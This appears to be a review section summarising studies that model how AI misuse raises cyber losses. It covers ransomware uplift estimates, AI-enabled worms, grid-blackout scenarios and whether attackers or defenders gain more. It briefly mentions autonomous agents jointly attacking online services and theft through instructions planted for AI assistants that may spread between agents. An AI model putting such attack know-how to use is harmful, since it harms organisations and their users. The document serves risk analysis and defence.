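The modeller chooses one type of attack and estimates four factors: how many attackers try it, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much a success costs the victim. The product of these factors is the expected loss per year. The attacker has to get through every step of the attack, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of getting through each step. The modeller then repeats the estimates for attackers who have AI. If AI raises each of the four factors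 by 20%, the expected loss roughly doubles.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind, covering attacks that range from deceptive emails sent by amateurs to espionage by states. The steps of each attack come from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. The figures for a world without AI come from crime statistics, security companies' reports and expert review.

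### Ransomware against smaller firms

One of the nine models deals with ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. In this model, criminal groups of about ten people rent the software from a larger gang and attack organizations with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through an unpatched flaw in software exposed to the internet and steal data before encrypting it, so that they can also threaten to publish it.

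To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 criminal affiliates worldwide and assume that 200 of these are ten-person groups. They assume that 40% of the groups (80) attack firms of this size, that 40% of those (32) both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those (about ten) get in through a software flaw. Each percentage is uncertain, so the true number could plausibly be from one to 40.

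Three methods of estimating how many attacks each group attempts a year gave 150, 350 and 400. The researchers chose 200, giving most weight to the lowest figure, which was based on the hours a group of ten can work.

A ransomware attempt has nine steps that can fail. Getting in works 60% of the time, running malicious code 50%, gaining higher privileges 70%, moving to other machines 65% and encrypting the files 80%. The other four steps are mostly easier. Although every step works at least half the time, all nine succeed in only 6.4% of attempts. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000 on average, of which $650,000 is for recovery. The other $165,000 is the ransom averaged over all victims, about 30% of whom pay, with an average payment of $550,000.

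The expected loss without AI is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year from 128 successful attacks. As a check, the researchers scaled up the groups' ransom income to cover all affiliates and got about $600 million a year. Ransom payments worldwide were $813 million in 2024, so the inputs are at least of the right order of magnitude.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked how each figure would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular hacking task. The tasks came from two benchmarks, one of hacking-contest puzzles and the other of real software flaws. The table shows the most likely values according to AI systems acting as experts, and its last row gives the product of each column.

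| Factor | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance that all nine steps succeed | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Loss per successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
| Product | $102 million | About $260 million | About $600 million |

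No single factor rises much more than twofold, but their product rises almost sixfold. The last row only illustrates how the factors combine. Each estimate has a wide and lopsided range, so multiplying the most likely values doesn't give the most likely loss.

Murray and colleagues instead ran a simulation that drew 100,000 random combinations from the full ranges. With the best AI of October 2025, the most likely loss was $103 million a year, and 90% of the results fell between $9 million and $1.7 billion. With AI that solves every task, the most likely loss was $196 million, with 90% of the results between $30 million and $2.9 billion. The $103 million is close to the $102 million without AI, but the two figures come from different calculations, so their similarity doesn't show that AI made no difference.

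### People and AI systems as estimators

Nine of the 43 security experts the researchers approached also gave estimates for the ransomware scenario. They used a form of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. Each had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the other eight the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five roles such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

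In the ransomware scenario, the AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the size of a loss, were up to 70% lower. The human experts therefore predicted a much larger increase in total losses, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, their results are too low by the human experts' standards.

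Those standards are uncertain too. One human expert gave a figure one-third of the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline. The AI estimator sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable model. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated loss fell when attackers got AI, partly because the AI estimator gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which left out the rare, very large losses that raise an average.

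The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their risk models assume that attackers can use AI without restrictions and that defenders don't respond, which both raise the estimates. The October 2025 setting makes the estimates lower than they would be for late 2026, because AI models have improved greatly since then.

### Worms that destroy data

Two studies from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) examine rarer, larger attacks. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) covers worms that encrypt or wipe data. Unlike the agent worms described earlier, these break into computers.

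Two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively in 2017. Both relied on exploits (working attacks on particular flaws) that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploits in April 2017, and within two months other people had used them in both worms. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the exploit is the hard part and that many more people could manage the rest. They use the term "elite exploit" for one that needs no action by the user, runs the attacker's code remotely, gains high privileges and works on very widely used software.

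Two data-destroying worms each did at least $1 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025. This gives a yearly probability of about 13% and an average loss of roughly $1 billion a year. Researchers surveyed security experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting) between July 2025 and January 2026 to estimate how AI would change these figures. Only 17 to 21 people took part in each round.

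The respondents were asked to assume that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work, and that anyone could download this AI without safeguards. Under that assumption, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, about 3.5 times the estimate without the assumption. The median superforecaster's estimate tripled to 15%.

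The 41% applies only if AI reaches the assumed level, so it is not the overall probability of such a worm. Someone who accepts the experts' figures and thinks AI has a 20% chance of reaching that level in a given year would put the overall probability at about 18%, compared with 12% if they thought AI had no chance of reaching it.

The median expert's estimate of total yearly damage rose from $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures implausible because they are about ten times the historical average of $1 billion. The proportional increases may be more reliable than the totals, and applied to the historical average, they would add between $2 billion and $4 billion a year. A separate model, which multiplies attackers' ability, their willingness and the likely damage, gave an increase of roughly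 $1 billion to $10 billion.

The researchers estimate that one worm could cause at most about $150 billion in damage. Their estimate is lower than simple extrapolations from WannaCry, which ran into the trillions, because a company may already have stopped work by the time a tenth of its computers are infected, so further infections cost it less. Newer versions of Windows also resist such worms better than those of 2017 did.

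Attackers may have less need for elite exploits if a worm can vary its methods. Such a worm could spread through many ordinary flaws, which are much easier to find than one that works on millions of machines. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* describes a prototype that, unlike older worms, does not depend on a single weakness and learns as it spreads. Its developers kept it in an isolated virtual environment.

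### A blackout for 100 million people

The other study, GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, estimates that an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in losses. That disruption, 700 million person-days without power, is about 10,000 times more than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The worst attack on record would therefore be equivalent to about 70,000 people losing power for one day.

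An attacker could try to physically damage critical equipment, or could set off a cascading blackout and then keep the power from coming back. GovAI found no single technical bottleneck for either approach. The main difficulty is operational, because the attacker would have to combine many kinds of skill in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. For example, if an attacker had to succeed against all 50 targets, with an independent 90% chance at each, the plan would work about once in 200 attempts. A worm avoids this problem because one good exploit works on every machine that has the flaw.

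The study concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions specific to the grid. An AI that let unskilled attackers cause such a blackout would probably be more dangerous in other ways. The most capable states may already be able to cause one, but fear of retaliation seems to deter them outside of war. Attacks causing $10 billion of damage look considerably easier, and GovAI thinks they may be a more useful warning threshold.

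A newsletter article from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, takes a more alarming view. *AI is assisting cyberattacks* argues that an AI able to carry out a whole attack on critical infrastructure by itself could be a superweapon comparable to nuclear weapons and easier to acquire. The two positions differ mainly on whether AI will provide coordination as well as technical skill. In the Hugging Face intrusion, about 700 agents took part in one attack over several days without a person directing them, which suggests that coordination may not remain scarce. However, those agents attacked a few connected online services rather than hundreds of power facilities with different equipment.

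Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, said in March 2026 that the US grid's expansion to meet demand from AI was giving adversaries more to attack (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). The US had until then avoided a large-scale breach of its grid.

### AI systems as the target

The nine scenarios from Murray and colleagues and the two from GovAI measure what attackers gain from using AI. None involves an attack on a deployed AI system, so the estimated risk would be the same for a bank that had installed no AI as for one with AI agents in every department.

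Murray and colleagues' method helps explain why they omitted theft through planted instructions. They preferred types of attack with a long record, and this type has almost none. They acknowledge that their approach works poorly for new types of attack, since multiplying zero past attacks by any improvement still gives zero.

A modeller could still include deployed AI systems as another way for attackers to get in. The attackers in the ransomware scenario enter through internet-facing software, which includes exposed AI servers. If these servers raised the chance of getting in from 60% to 70%, the expected loss from attackers without AI would rise from $102 million to about $119 million.

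Much less data is available for modeling theft through an AI office assistant. Published success rates for planted instructions range from 0.1% to over 80%, which alone could change the estimated loss 800-fold. Nobody has good figures for the number of hostile messages or the average loss.

GovAI's worm study suggests also modeling an instruction that spreads between personal agents. It would need no action by the user and would have whatever permissions the agents had. Halstead and Righetti count software as widely used if it runs on more than ten million systems, and Meta's Muse passed ten million accounts within weeks. No one has shown that such an instruction could spread through Muse, but a product can now reach that scale before outsiders have had much time to test it.

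### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Risk models that leave out defenders' reactions can't show whether AI will increase losses overall, because defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) starts from Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 result that further investment by both sides helps the attacker when both invest little and the defender when both invest a lot.

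As AI gets better at finding flaws, it could make software less safe for a while and much safer later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find a random 10% of them. Defenders fix what they find, so attackers are left with an average of nine usable flaws. If better tools let both sides find 50%, attackers have 25. If both find 90%, the number falls back to nine, and at 99% it is about one. Defenders do even better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which may happen when they use the same AI model.

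Murphy and Stone's main objection is that many organisations will not keep up. These "trailing-edge organizations", as they call them, run old software, have few security staff and are slow to install fixes. If such a firm still fixes only 10% of its flaws when attackers can find 90%, the attackers can use 81 of every 100 flaws. In a UK government survey the paper cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had trained staff in security during the previous year.

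These firms have been fairly safe because skilled criminals are scarce and had better targets. Suppose an attack costs $5,000 in skilled work and has a 2% chance of earning $100,000. The expected return is $2,000, so a criminal who cares only about money leaves the firm alone. If AI reduces the cost to $500, the same attack becomes profitable, even though the firm's defences are no worse. Murphy and Stone expect a surge of such attacks, and think most of these firms will invest in defence only after suffering serious damage.

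The argument is weaker for firms that rent most of their software, because the provider fixes it for them. Murphy and Stone accept that this gives small firms some protection, but point out that many also depend on their own programs, which no provider will fix. These programs have recently come to include custom agents and MCP servers.

Cost may also favour attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the most powerful AI increasingly needs a lot of computing power to run. Defenders may be unable to afford it for everything they must protect, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. This matters most for software that only one firm uses. For a widely used library, one thorough search for flaws protects everyone who installs the fixes, so the cost per user can be tiny.

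Others doubt that better hacking tools will increase losses in proportion, because much of a criminal operation isn't technical. In the ransomware study, the AI estimators noted that a new group also needs money, criminal contacts and the ability to manage a long campaign without being caught. The human experts pointed out that whether a victim pays often depends on company policy, and that attackers already set demands according to what a firm can afford. These are good reasons to expect AI to increase the number of break-ins more than the profit from each one. They apply less to attackers who want to destroy data, who don't need anyone to pay.

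Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, asked experts in AI and security how the balance between attackers and defenders would change. On average, respondents expected it to favour attackers by 31.7% within two years, 12.8% within five and 0.46% within ten. These percentages describe the expected balance, not a rise in attacks. The survey is a weak guide to expert opinion in general because the researchers sent it to colleagues, asked them to pass it on, and received only 34 completed responses.

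Halstead and Righetti reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning. They expect a model that is better at finding and exploiting flaws to increase the risk for two weeks to three months, because AI speeds up attacks and the development of fixes more than the installation of those fixes. After six to 12 months, defenders may start to benefit as new software that its makers have already checked with AI replaces old software. These estimates are for a single improvement in AI. If a much better model appeared every six months and each one brought three months of higher risk, users would face higher risk half the time.

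### What Claude Mythos changed

Most of these forecasts predate April 2026, when Anthropic presented Claude Mythos. Until then, AI had been much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Halstead and Righetti compare two Anthropic models on the same flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and those worked only in a test environment without some of a modern browser's protections. Mythos produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more cases.

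Evidence of how quickly AI can write exploits strengthened the case for sharp growth in risk. Murphy and Stone cite earlier research in which human specialists took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into an exploit. In one test, Mythos wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, finishing the first 31 minutes after the fix became available. The firms that Murphy and Stone worry about may take months to install a fix.

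Even a fast response is too slow if attackers can write an exploit in an hour. After the 2021 attacks on Microsoft's Exchange mail servers, owners fixed 80% of the servers within ten days and more than 92% within 23 days. An attacker who needed 23 days to write an exploit would have found fewer than 8% of the servers still vulnerable, while one who needed an hour would have found nearly all of them vulnerable.

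Mythos also strengthened the case that AI helps defenders. It found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic at first gave access only to about 150 vetted organisations that defend software. This resembled a policy in Halstead and Righetti's survey, in which selected defenders get a powerful model four months before everyone else. The median respondents thought this policy would reduce the risk of a major worm, but several others doubted that four months was long enough to fix so many flaws.

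In 2026, the number of published vulnerabilities rose faster than the number of exploited ones, which is consistent with the view that AI helps both attackers and defenders. These counts provide little information about firms that never install the patches.

Several sceptical claims from 2025 no longer hold:

- Potter and colleagues wrote that AI could write simple exploits but could not combine them into chains. Mythos built a chain that takes full control of a FreeBSD file server without any action by a user, and eight that gain the highest privileges on Windows.
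- Potter and colleagues also found no measurable effect of AI on developing and installing repairs. AI tools have since contributed to fixes for hundreds of published flaws, though installation still depends largely on the software's users.
- In Murray and colleagues' study, the AI estimators reasoned that current AI could not give meaningful help with the sophisticated exploits needed against large infrastructure. That estimate is now out of date, and the study's results for more capable AI are probably a better guide.
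- The median expert in GovAI's survey expected AI to reach the assumed level for elite exploits in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report gives both sets of dates). Halstead and Righetti now consider these forecasts conservative.

Other doubts remain. None of the exploits that Halstead and Righetti describe meets all four of their criteria. The FreeBSD exploit, for example, falls short because FreeBSD runs on only a small fraction of servers. Expert teams with very large computing budgets produced these exploits, whereas GovAI's scenario requires lone hackers of moderate skill to do the same. The claim that large attacks need scarce operational skill is also better supported for power grids than for online services.

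In GovAI's scenario, anyone can also download the model and use it without safeguards. Mythos did not meet that condition, because Anthropic restricted access to it and added strong safeguards to Fable, the version it released to the public. Halstead and Righetti think it is hard to rule out that a downloadable model of the same ability would reach their threshold. If downloadable models lag by the usual six months to a year in hacking ability, one equivalent to Mythos would appear between October 2026 and April 2027.
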